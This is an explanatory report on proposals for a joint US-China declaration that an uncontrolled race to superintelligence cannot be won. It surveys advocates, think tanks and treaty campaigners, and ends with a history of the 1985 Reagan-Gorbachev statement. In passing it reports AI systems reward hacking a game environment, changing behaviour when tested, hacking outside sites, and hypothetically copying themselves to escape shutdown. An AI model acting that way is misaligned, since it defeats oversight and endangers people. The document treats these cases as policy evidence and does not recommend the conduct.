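# Proposals for a joint US–China declaration that an uncontrolled AI race cannot be won

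## What the proposals ask for and the claim behind them

Some analysts and campaigners want the presidents of the United States and China to issue a short joint statement that neither country would gain from artificial intelligence (AI) that humans cannot control, and that nobody can win a race to build it. They model it on the statement Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to in Geneva in November 1985, that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. As of early December 2026, the AI declaration was still only a proposal.

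Mark Beall's proposal asks for very little on paper. Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and now president of the AI Policy Network, wanted the May 2026 summit in Beijing to end with "a single sentence in a joint statement acknowledging shared AI risk". Beall's Townhall article, *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), also asks for one official on each side with the authority to follow the sentence up. Beall still wants the United States to tighten export controls and compete all-out over models, chips and markets, cooperating only on dangers that neither government can handle alone.

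Whether the sentence is worth signing depends first on whether it is true. The argument for it uses three terms that need explaining.

### Alignment, superintelligence and loss of control

*Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers train modern systems partly with rewards that stand in for what they want, rather than programming the goals directly, and a capable system may find a way to get the reward without doing what they want. In RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025), Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, gives the example of OpenAI's ChatGPT, which hacked its virtual environment to disable its opponent in a game it could not win. A person who asks for a win normally means a win by the rules, which the system did not follow.

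Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that rewards shape what a system does, but why it does so remains largely unknown. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and then lead to different behaviour in use. Testing is of limited help because the leading systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

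*Superintelligence* is AI, not yet built, that is far more capable than humans at nearly all mental tasks. Researchers who argue that nobody can win the race use the word in this sense. Superintelligence would surpass artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans in all areas, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. The Trump administration, however, uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. After the September 2026 summit in Washington, the White House said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to use it in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A presidential promise to keep "super intelligence" under human control could therefore refer to all AI, including today's chatbots, or only to machines that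 do not yet exist.

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, engineers might decide to switch off a superintelligent system and find that it has already copied itself across the internet. Rendall and colleagues add a scenario from the researcher Lukas Gloor, in which the system sends its own code to foreign governments with little to lose and promises to help them dominate the world. None of this requires malice. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill while building a hydroelectric plant.

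Experts define "loss of control" differently. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed definitions and found that some include failures that already happen in current systems, while others cover only very advanced AI or cases with no clear way to regain control. Apollo's own scale runs from "deviation" through "bounded" to "strict" loss of control. Two governments could therefore sign a declaration containing the phrase with different events in mind.

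The definition of loss of control also affects how near the danger looks. The International AI Safety Report concluded in February 2026 that AI systems could not yet bring about loss of control, and that the evidence was too thin to determine when or how they might, according to Computer Weekly. Since then, Rendall and colleagues have argued that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. They cite summer 2026 investigations by OpenAI, the evaluation group METR and Britain's AI Security Institute into security incidents. Such incidents might count as loss of control under the loosest definitions, but not under the strictest.

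### The no-winner claim

The case for a declaration rests on a short argument:

1. Being first to build superintelligence pays only if the builder controls it.
2. Racing to be first cuts the time and care that go into control.
3. A superintelligence that nobody controls harms the country that built it along with everyone else.
4. A race run in this way therefore has no winner.

Beall (2025) made the argument briefly to Congress in June 2025, testifying that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". Rendall and colleagues, writing for scholars of international relations in October 2026, present the current case in full and distinguish three dangers that politicians tend to treat as one.

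A country that races to build AI risks losing to its rival, provoking a war, or losing control of the technology. The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. AI capability is harder to count than missiles, so two governments can disagree about who is ahead, and a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive lead has a motive to strike before that happens. Faster military AI also leaves less time to think in a crisis. The danger of losing control makes an AI race different from earlier arms races, because a country could overtake its rival, avoid war, and still lose.

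Countries are drawn into such a race by the prospect of what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining this as a lead in technology and other advantages large enough to allow complete world domination. Advocates of racing expect superintelligence to give that lead to whoever controls it. If nobody controls it, its builder does not gain the advantage. Rendall and colleagues make the same point using their field's concepts of anarchy and hierarchy. States now live in anarchy, with no authority above them. Superintelligence could place one state at the top of a hierarchy or, if it escaped control, occupy the top itself.

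*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains most clearly why losing control of a superintelligence would also harm the country that built it, though it takes no position on how likely that loss is. It starts from what advocates of racing already believe, that superintelligence could overwhelm the armed forces of a nuclear power. A system that powerful with no one in charge of it would threaten the state that made it as well as that state's enemies. If the advocates are right, losing control is also more likely, because one country can pull decisively ahead only if capabilities leap very quickly, and a quick leap leaves the least time to work out methods of control. A sceptic can reject this argument by supposing that superintelligence would be much weaker, but that also removes most of the reason for racing. Katzke and Futerman add that even a system that obeyed its makers would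 give a handful of people enough power to end democratic government at home.

Simple arithmetic supports the claim that racing cuts the time for control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that a race doubles the speed of development. Each generation of AI then stays at the frontier for half as long, so researchers have half as long to study it and use it in their safety work before a more capable one replaces it. Racing also weakens the ability to stop. In a model that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, a developer stays safe as long as the capabilities it has built remain below the level it knows how to handle. Tests can show that a developer is close to that level, but this is of little use if competition keeps the company or government from pausing.

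Versions of this reasoning circulate in China too. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements from both countries, including a paper in which computer scientists at Peking University warned that runaway self-improvement in AI would by default end in catastrophe. Because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risk, their collection shows that some prominent people hold such views but not how common the views are. A text from CISS, the international security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, lists loss of control among the problems that neither country can solve alone and proposes that the two see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors.

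### Where sceptics disagree

Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, omits the question of control. More careful defenders of racing address it, and most dispute the premise that racing reduces the time and care spent on control.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead can use part of it to slow down at the dangerous moment and get safety right. A country level with its rival has no such margin. The leading AI companies favour another argument, that progress on alignment depends on progress in AI because researchers need powerful systems to study and may soon need them to help with the research. On this view, slowing AI would also slow alignment research.

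Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant that frontier systems may help, but answer that a race still shortens each system's useful life. Rendall and colleagues reply to Aschenbrenner that China might not remain passive while the United States built its lead, and that Washington might not choose to use that lead for safety. These replies do not refute the idea that a large lead would help, but they make it doubtful that the lead would last or that anyone would use it as Aschenbrenner hopes. A declaration addresses a close race, in which neither country has a lead to use.

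Other sceptics doubt that there is a danger to control. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define an intelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of and still be real, as viruses were before modern medicine. Their reply shows that an inconceivable threat is not necessarily improbable, but it gives no positive reason for alarm. Any such reason has to come from how actual systems behave. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review of that evidence by Rose Hadshar, which concluded that extreme confidence in either direction was hard to justify.

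Some writers question whether the two countries are racing towards the same thing. In *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (2025), Gregory Kulacki of the Union of Concerned Scientists treats the contest for superintelligence as a story that American technology magnates and their supporters in government tell. Rendall and colleagues partly agree. They see little public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, and fear that American talk of a race could push it into one. On their account, a declaration would ask China to renounce something it may not be doing.

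A government can also accept every step of the no-winner claim and race anyway. Katzke and Futerman show this with invented odds. In their example, Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If Washington regards the two outcomes as equally bad, building is the safer choice. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument on September 8, 2026, when he said that the United States cannot pause because "the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank). His objection concerns what the other side will do, so the proposals call for a statement by both presidents. Rendall and colleagues instead place their hopes in joint safety research and in sharing any solution to alignment with rivals.

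### What a joint leaders' declaration is

A joint leaders' declaration is a statement that two heads of state or government issue together in agreed words. It is normally a political commitment, which is a promise between governments that does not bind them in international law.

A treaty binds the countries that sign it and usually spells out what each must do. The article *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, for instance, calls for an agreement that would limit AI development only when a serious threat such as loss of control came too close. Negotiators would have to agree on what counts as too close, what each country must then stop doing, and how the other could check. A one-sentence declaration can leave all of that open, which makes it easier to agree on but also easier to ignore.

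A unilateral statement commits only the government that makes it. In October 2024, a Biden administration memorandum barred the use of AI to get around the existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons. China had resisted any public declaration on the subject until it joined one the following month, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. In that agreement, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Biden's former national security adviser in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026). But it was not a formal agreement, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

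A readout is one government's published summary of a meeting, and the other government may publish a different one. The White House account of what Trump and Xi decided to call AI is one side's summary. An official's spoken recollection is weaker evidence than a readout. The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) reports that on November 20, 2026, after Trump and Xi had met in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that AI makes. Anyone who wanted to hold Xi to that would need the Chinese wording.

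A joint declaration would mainly add agreed wording, which may make little difference. Katzke and Futerman, who favour cooperation, class a public promise to cooperate as a relatively weak form of commitment, because a state that breaks it risks only its credibility and perhaps some social penalty. The proposals therefore raise the questions of what the declaration would oblige either government, or any AI company, to do, and whether anyone would behave differently once the two presidents had made it.

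## Who has proposed a declaration, and in what words

A declaration's obligations would depend on its wording, but few of the people who want a joint statement from Trump and Xi have drafted one. Most name a subject and a summit and leave the wording to diplomats. A handful argue that nobody can win a race to superintelligence. More want the two governments to admit a shared fear of losing control of AI. Some think any statement is too little and ask for a treaty.

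### That nobody can win the race

There are few explicit AI versions of the 1985 sentence. The best-known advocates of cooperation tell Congress or newspaper readers in their own words that an uncontrolled AI race would have no winner, but then ask for something other than a joint declaration.

Beall came closest to proposing such a declaration, in testimony to the House select committee on China on June 25, 2025. The line that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" keeps the first half of the 1985 sentence but drops the second, that the war must never be fought. A country can try to survive a race while running in it, so the line does not rule out racing. Beall also used a different precedent, the superpowers' retreat from nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, 23 years before the Geneva summit. Beall was telling Americans what they should recognise and did not offer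 a text for Beijing to sign.

Beall told the committee that the United States is in two races with China, one for commercial and military advantage, which America should try to win, and one towards superintelligence. For the second, Beall suggested a narrow dialogue with Beijing and perhaps a treaty, if the two sides could find adequate ways to verify each other's compliance. By May 2026 Beall was asking for less. The single sentence proposed for the Beijing summit would acknowledge a danger but would not state that the race cannot be won.

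An earlier appeal, *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023), quotes Reagan's own words to sum up mutual assured destruction, in which either superpower would have destroyed itself by attacking the other. Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison wanted Biden and Xi to talk privately about AI arms control around the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco in November 2023, but they did not suggest an AI version of Reagan's words. Each leader would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then prepare the next round of talks.

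Kissinger and Allison preferred talking to giving up the technology because, they argued, no great power has ever given up a technology that it feared a rival might use to threaten its survival. If they are right, a declaration that sounds like a promise to stop will fail. Their argument is much weaker against a declaration that only warns of a danger.

In a July 2025 article for RealClearWire, Hausenloy wrote that the winner of an uncontrolled race "might not be China or America, but the AI systems themselves". Hausenloy appeals to Trump's record as a dealmaker and his hopes of a Nobel Peace Prize. The proposed US–China deal would let both countries compete over ordinary AI but stop anyone from building superintelligence. Washington would track data centres by their power consumption and could threaten cyberattacks on any that broke the rules. Hausenloy thinks the threat may be unnecessary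 because many Chinese academics already share the fear of superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman give the longest argument that the race is self-defeating, and they too ask for something other than a declaration. They model the race as an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers restraint if it expects the same from the other, and otherwise prefers to race. Each state lacks evidence of what its rival is doing, so they propose a system of verification.

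Comparisons with Reagan and Gorbachev are easier to find than proposals for a declaration like theirs. After the Beijing summit of May 2026, The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, drew a comparison with the two leaders' bargaining rather than their joint statement. It recalled how despondent they had looked when a negotiation failed, and hoped that Trump and Xi would use their three remaining chances to meet that year to work out a way of living with AI.

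Reagan and Gorbachev's wording would also be awkward to copy. They renounced a war that neither was fighting, but AI companies in both countries are already competing hard. A sentence saying that an AI race must not be run would condemn what those companies do every day, and the two presidents would have to say whether they intended that.

### That both countries fear losing control

Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a statement about loss of control at the first International Dialogue on AI Safety, held near Oxford in October 2023. CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives their statement in English and Chinese. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, convened the meeting with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University. Nineteen people signed, four of them from institutions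 in China. Max Tegmark, president of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, also signed.

The scientists' key words are that "future AI systems may escape human control altogether". The Chinese version uses a phrase meaning to break away completely from human control, so the two texts describe the same event. That matters because Chinese and American writers both define "loss of control" in many ways. The scientists also wanted governments to register the most capable models, require independent audits and define red lines, with the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed one. They asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety.

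Another joint statement, which Wasil and Durgin quote, says that in the Cold War "international scientific and governmental coordination helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe". None of the signatories could make commitments for a government, but anyone drafting an official text could start from language that prominent scientists in both countries have accepted.

Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, thinks such unofficial meetings should continue but sees "no substitute for direct government-to-government engagement". In a January 2026 article, he calls for sustained talks between senior officials rather than a new statement. He lists terrorists' use of AI, accidental military escalation and a market crash first, and mentions a powerful misaligned system only when "looking further ahead". He adds that the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons took more than a year to negotiate,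 although hardly anyone would have argued for the opposite. A statement on loss of control could easily take longer, because experts dispute both what the term means and how likely it is to happen.

The think tank that made the fullest request for such a sentence hoped to have it within weeks. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) came out in September, before a planned AI dialogue between ministers and a meeting between Trump and Xi later that month. It proposes five results, which it calls deliverables:

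1. An "AI red phone" on which the two governments could raise urgent safety concerns. The Center concedes that earlier hotlines between them have a mixed history.
2. A definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require both countries to slow down. China's state broadcaster had already asked for a distinction between such threats and mere technological competition. The Center would begin with a narrow definition and widen it over time.
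3. A working group on slowing development, with a date for its next meeting. Officials, scientists, companies and independent safety groups from both countries would take part.
4. A joint declaration that researchers should publish their latest work on alignment and on controlling AI models.
5. A joint statement by Trump and Xi "affirming their concerns about risks from misalignment and loss of control". It would also commit them to further dialogue on slowing the frontier.

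The presidents' statement has the least practical content of the five. The Center wants it to serve as an official message of concern to people around the world, and thinks many groups will not take slowing down seriously until a government calls it at least a possibility.

The declaration on research would place more demands on companies. The Center reasons that a country gains no lasting advantage by hiding a good method of controlling AI, because a rival without the method is more likely to build uncontrollable AI. It would consider publishing some American safety research even if China published none, since Chinese developers might build the methods into models that anyone can download. Rendall and colleagues also favour sharing, and point out that the United States told other countries about permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent a nuclear weapon from being armed without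 the right code.

The Center uses *pacing* to mean deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work can keep up. The word comes from a 2026 open letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies. They warned that AI capabilities might soon outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and urged the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". "Automated" refers to AI systems that help build their own successors. The letter did not specify how pacing would work.

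OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed the letter. Both had disclosed in July that internal models had hacked outside sites. They paused training on new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed training. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing", and OpenAI's chief scientist has also written about coordinating to slow down, but neither company has adopted a formal pause. Since both want to slow down with others, the two presidents could at least use a statement to tell them that governments might help arrange it.

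The Center for American Progress says that none of this requires trust between Washington and Beijing. The Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and an AI system that caused chaos across the country could threaten its rule. The Center thinks the party probably worries less about Chinese laboratories, which the party believes it can manage, than about an American one that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. That would give Beijing a selfish reason to learn what Washington is doing about the danger. The Center also notes that the Trump administration, despite its dislike of regulation, had set up a secret system that in practice licenses frontier models.

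This is a better argument for talking than for slowing down. Beijing may want American companies to take more care, and Washington may want the same of Chinese ones, without either wanting to hold back its own. The Center's view of what Chinese leaders fear is also partly conjecture, which its plan for the meeting would test with little effort. American officials would begin with a technical briefing on the incident in which OpenAI's AI hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and take questions from the Chinese side. They would then ask directly whether China was open to pacing.

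At the September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to something like the phone line and the working group. CBS News reported that they agreed to an AI safety channel, and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes their later agreement to keep humans in charge of major military decisions, which covers a narrower subject than the Center had in mind.

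In April 2026 Beall spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing making the case for a shared concern, along with Steven Kelly, a former White House cybersecurity official, and Karson Elmgren, who studies China's AI policy. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes how they divided the argument. Beall drew on Western and Confucian thought to argue for restraint. Elmgren explained how layers of monitoring, some of them run by AI, could supervise systems too complex for people to watch alone. Kelly adapted methods that intelligence agencies use to spot a coming crisis, so that governments might notice early signs of lost control.

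They said that common cause on such risks "is not a concession", and they wanted structured dialogue. They came home convinced that a basis for dialogue existed. However, they don't name the people they met in private or report anything those people said, so a reader cannot tell how much official support they found.

### Statements that record what each side would do anyway

Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander expect much less from the talks than the Center for American Progress does. In a July 2026 commentary for Brookings, they advise the two governments not to aim for a treaty "or even shared norms". They want government experts to meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, without trading concessions. They think even red lines, which other analysts had proposed for the dialogue, should wait until the two sides have rebuilt a minimum of trust.

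Leaders could still announce an understanding under this plan, and MacCarthy and Schonander offer the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons as the model. Each government had its own reasons for keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, so diplomats negotiated "the timing and context of the announcement, not the adherence to the policy". China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* also treats the sentence as something to build on, and says it was more than the two governments had agreed on any other shared problem in fifteen years. That overstates it, because Barack Obama and Xi announced climate targets together in 2014.

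Each government could easily honour a sentence on loss of control made in this way, because it would only be reporting a decision it had already taken. Such a declaration could not cover pacing, which neither government has decided on. It might even leave out loss of control. MacCarthy and Schonander suggest a short list of risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and failures that damage critical infrastructure. They mention alignment and control as ways to reduce those risks, but do not list escape from human control as a separate danger.

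MacCarthy and Schonander credit the idea of parallel action to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank. An essay on "AI safety in parallel" from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes binding, enforceable agreements as "probably not possible right now". It predicts that each country will reduce the risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and that the most important decisions will be domestic. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, written for *Time* that September, Julian Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) judge that the two countries "aren't ready to slow down" but have plenty to discuss. That same month, the Center for American Progress was asking the two countries to discuss slowing down.

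The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) proposes a more hawkish version. It suspects that Beijing sees AI dialogues mainly as a way to get technology it needs to catch up. CFR would limit any regular dialogue to safety and combine it with a "maximum pressure" campaign of tighter export controls. Beall also supports tighter controls, so someone can want a joint statement without favoring a softer trade policy. However, Xi might not want to sign one during such a campaign.

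Zhao (2026), in *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should align on AI*, argues that governments should not wait for better evidence that loss of control is likely, because when the harm could be systemic and irreversible, "preparation must precede certainty". This is a reason to prepare, but it doesn't settle whether a statement counts as preparation.

### Those who want a treaty

Supporters of a treaty generally accept that an uncontrolled AI race cannot be won, but they doubt that the two governments will act on this separately. An article in the South China Morning Post, written after the tariff truce of 2025, says that Xi and Trump "must sign an AI safety treaty". An international network of AI safety institutes, with China as a member, would decide which models were safe. The United States and China might each refuse to regulate AI alone for fear of giving the other an advantage, and a treaty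 would bind both. On this reasoning, a declaration would not solve the problem, because each government would learn what the other thinks but not whether it will hold back.

Conservative American outlets have run similar appeals, usually invoking Trump's reputation as a dealmaker. *Tech insiders are building bunkers*, published in the Washington Examiner before Xi's September 2026 visit, begins with *The Art of the Deal* and calls for a strong agreement "to end the reckless competition". A piece in The Western Journal compares current American thinking with the domino theory, which led the United States into Vietnam because it misread its opponents. It argues that the mistake today is to believe that superintelligence is easy to control and that China wants it.

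Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and calls for "an international prohibition on the development of superintelligent AI", with monitoring on the principle of "trust but verify", in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). Miotti argues that voluntary safety reviews and export controls are inadequate because research on controlling AI is falling far behind AI itself, with no technical solution in sight. Even if one scientist found a solution, Miotti argues, nothing would stop another company or country from going ahead without it. Miotti does not discuss a presidential statement, but the same objection applies, since a statement would not stop them either.

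Miotti thinks countries could enforce a ban because advanced AI needs scarce equipment and enormous buildings. One company in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, one in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and satellites can see the data centres. But better algorithms and smaller hardware could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

Rendall and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same trend. They argue that if developers will eventually be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware, restrictions can only delay it, and joint safety research might succeed where restrictions fail. Miotti sees the trend as a reason to hurry. The disagreement depends partly on how valuable the delay would be. A ten-year ban would be valuable if researchers used the time to solve alignment, but much less so otherwise.

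Kissinger and Allison wrote in 2023 that proposals to pause or abolish AI repeated ideas from the nuclear era that had failed because they required leading states to give up sovereignty. Miotti replies that people once thought nuclear non-proliferation was hopeless too, and that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the existing nuclear powers kept their weapons, while a ban on superintelligence would have to bind the two countries most able to build it.

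Miotti ends by saying that widespread recognition of the threat and the political will to act on it are still missing. A joint declaration could supply some of that recognition, so people campaigning for a treaty need not oppose a declaration. The risk for Miotti's side is that the two governments would sign it and consider the matter closed.

Some proposals fall between a statement and a treaty. One is the Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, which Thomas Greminger, a Swiss ambassador, supports in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). States would agree on how to define extreme risks, on minimum safeguards and on ways to respond together, without heavy regulation. Greminger thinks a shared perception of threat may be enough to get rivals to negotiate.

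The newspaper columnist Thomas Friedman, working with the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie, proposes a different message in *The one danger that should unite the US and China*. Washington and Beijing would announce, "We have created a zone of trusted AI", and other countries would have to meet the same standard to trade or connect with them. The two governments would first set up working groups on technology, law and diplomacy, and build an automatic referee into AI products to block harmful actions. The announcement would therefore come after years of joint work, whereas the single sentence Beall wanted in Beijing was meant to begin that work.

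### The proposals by wording

| Proposal | Key words | Occasion | Follow-up requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No winner** | | | |
| Beall, June 2025 | "cannot be won – only survived" | None named | Narrow dialogue, perhaps a treaty with verification |
| Hausenloy in RealClearWire, July 2025 | Winner may be "the AI systems themselves" | None named | An enforced deal against superintelligence |
| **Shared concern** | | | |
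| Scientists' statement, published by CHAI, October 2023 | "may escape human control altogether" | Before Britain's AI Safety Summit | Registration, audits, red lines, more safety research |
| Beall, May 2026 | "acknowledging shared AI risk" | Beijing summit, May 2026 | One official on each side with authority to act |
| Kelly and colleagues, May 2026 | Common cause "is not a concession" | Beijing summit, May 2026 | Structured dialogue on loss of control |
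| Center for American Progress, September 2026 | "concerns about risks from misalignment and loss of control" | Trump–Xi meeting, late September 2026 | Talks on pacing |
| **Talks, with no new sentence** | | | |
| Kissinger and Allison, 2023 | "AI arms control" | Around the San Francisco summit, November 2023 | Scientific advisers, later an international agency |
| Sullivan, January 2026 | "direct government-to-government engagement" | None named | Sustained talks between senior officials |
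| Brookings, July 2026 | The 2024 nuclear sentence as a model | AI dialogue agreed in May 2026 | Regular exchanges between technical experts |
| **Treaty or other agreement** | | | |
| South China Morning Post, 2025 | "no unsafe AI may be developed" | After the 2025 tariff truce | Safety institutes to judge models |
| Friedman, 2025 | "a zone of trusted AI" | None named | Working groups and a built-in referee |
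| Miotti, June 2026 | "international prohibition" | None named | Monitoring, sanctions and export controls |
| GCSP, August 2026 | "Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk" | None named | Shared definitions and minimum safeguards |
| Washington Examiner, 2026 | "end the reckless competition" | Xi's visit, September 2026 | A strong international agreement |

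## The 1985 Reagan–Gorbachev statement and what came of it

Reagan had been saying that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought for more than three years before Gorbachev joined him in 1985. He used the sentence in a radio address on April 17, 1982, while a campaign to freeze nuclear weapons was spreading across the United States. He told those who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you," and said that every American government of the nuclear age had had to recognise that such a war could not be won and must never be fought (Reagan Library, 1982).

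Reagan disagreed with them on policy. In the same address, he called for public support for the American military build-up and rejected a freeze because it would preserve Soviet advantages, according to a New York Times summary reproduced in Ultimate70s' *Saturday April 17, 1982* (1982). That November, he told Americans in a televised address that "while the Soviet Union has raced, we have not" (Reagan Library, 1982).

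The sentence was partly an answer to the protesters. Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* places it among the administration's efforts to calm them, and quotes an official happily reporting that audiences liked Reagan's new understanding of their nuclear fears. But Reagan also meant it. The historians Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, trace his horror of nuclear weapons to his Hollywood days. In 1979 he visited the command centre in Colorado that would track a Soviet attack, and its commander admitted that a single large missile "would blow us away".

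Relations with Moscow grew much worse after the 1982 address. In 1983 Reagan called the Soviet Union an evil empire and announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for a space-based shield against missiles. Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner, Soviet negotiators walked out of the arms talks, and the KGB warned that a NATO exercise might be cover for a surprise attack. Shultz, Reagan's former secretary of state, recalls in *The War That Must Never Be Fought* that Reagan repeated the sentence from his 1982 address in his State of the Union message of January 1984. This time Reagan addressed it to the Soviet people.

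### How the sentence got into the statement

The Soviet government put Reagan's sentence into a draft for the Geneva summit. A Soviet diplomat handed the draft to an American counterpart on November 11, 1985, eight days before the leaders met. The draft is in the papers of Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, at the Reagan Library (*Matlock Chron November 1985 (4)*). Matlock suggested that the Americans "sit on their draft" and keep discussing only the items that interested them.

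According to Hunt and Reynolds, Washington had no draft of its own because Reagan's advisers were fighting one another over SDI. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger and the CIA's director, William Casey, did not want to negotiate over weapons programmes. George Shultz, then secretary of state, thought the programmes might be worth trading. In early November the Pentagon's intelligence agency warned Weinberger that Moscow might propose new "principles" for preventing nuclear war to get rid of SDI, and Weinberger asked the White House to show Reagan the warning. Shultz kept Weinberger from going to Geneva.

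These objections were to signing a general document with Moscow and to the document's possible effect on SDI. The sentence itself was harder for Reagan's officials to oppose, because Reagan had told a radio audience before the summit that he had said it "many times", according to a text held by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media.

Even at Geneva the Americans were slow to negotiate. Shultz recalls in his memoir, excerpted on the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's site, that the Soviets wanted to start on a communiqué but Reagan had not yet authorised a real negotiation. On the last evening, according to an American record also on the site, Shultz complained that work on the text was going backward and asked Gorbachev to make his people stay up all night, as the Americans would. Rozanne Ridgway of the State Department and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh of the Soviet foreign ministry finished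 the text at about six in the morning on November 21, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The leaders issued the statement a few hours later.

The final text, at the Reagan Library (1985), keeps the Soviet draft's sentence but omits most of what Moscow had attached to it.

| Subject | Soviet draft, November 11 | Joint statement, November 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The two countries "will base their relations on the fact that" nobody can win it and nobody must fight it | They "have agreed that" nobody can win it and nobody must fight it |
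| Military superiority | "Consequently", they will not seek it or infringe on each other's legitimate security interests | They will not seek it |
| Long-term aim | Eliminating all nuclear arms everywhere | Limiting and reducing nuclear arms |
| 1972 treaty on missile defences | Both will strictly abide by it | No mention |
| Earlier limits on strategic weapons | Neither will undercut them if the other shows restraint | No mention |

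The word "consequently" had made restraint in armaments follow from the sentence about war. Without it, the pledge not to seek superiority is no longer tied to that sentence, and the statement neither defines superiority nor provides a way to tell whether either side is seeking it. Washington could easily accept the pledge because the American arms control agency, in a paper prepared that October, had already described the Western aim as balance rather than superiority and treated SDI as compatible with that aim. Moscow saw SDI as an attempt to gain superiority. Because the term was undefined, both governments could sign the pledge and continue as before.

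The sentence on nuclear war takes up part of one paragraph in a long and mostly practical statement. The leaders agreed to speed up the arms talks, endorsed the principle of cutting nuclear arms by half, and promised that any agreement would include effective verification. They also planned two further summits, new consulates, and cooperation on cancer research and fusion power.

### From Geneva to the arms treaties

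At home, Gorbachev stressed the declaration against nuclear war and played down the dispute over SDI, while Reagan presented the summit as a victory because he had not given SDI up, according to the National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005). According to a later Archive briefing, momentum on arms control "had all but disappeared" after Geneva. In January 1986 Gorbachev surprised Washington with a public plan to abolish nuclear weapons by the year 2000. Reagan took more than a month to reply and answered only the first part of the plan. In May, the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks* (1986) found that the two sides roughly agreed on how much to reduce strategic forces but were still far apart on how to do it.

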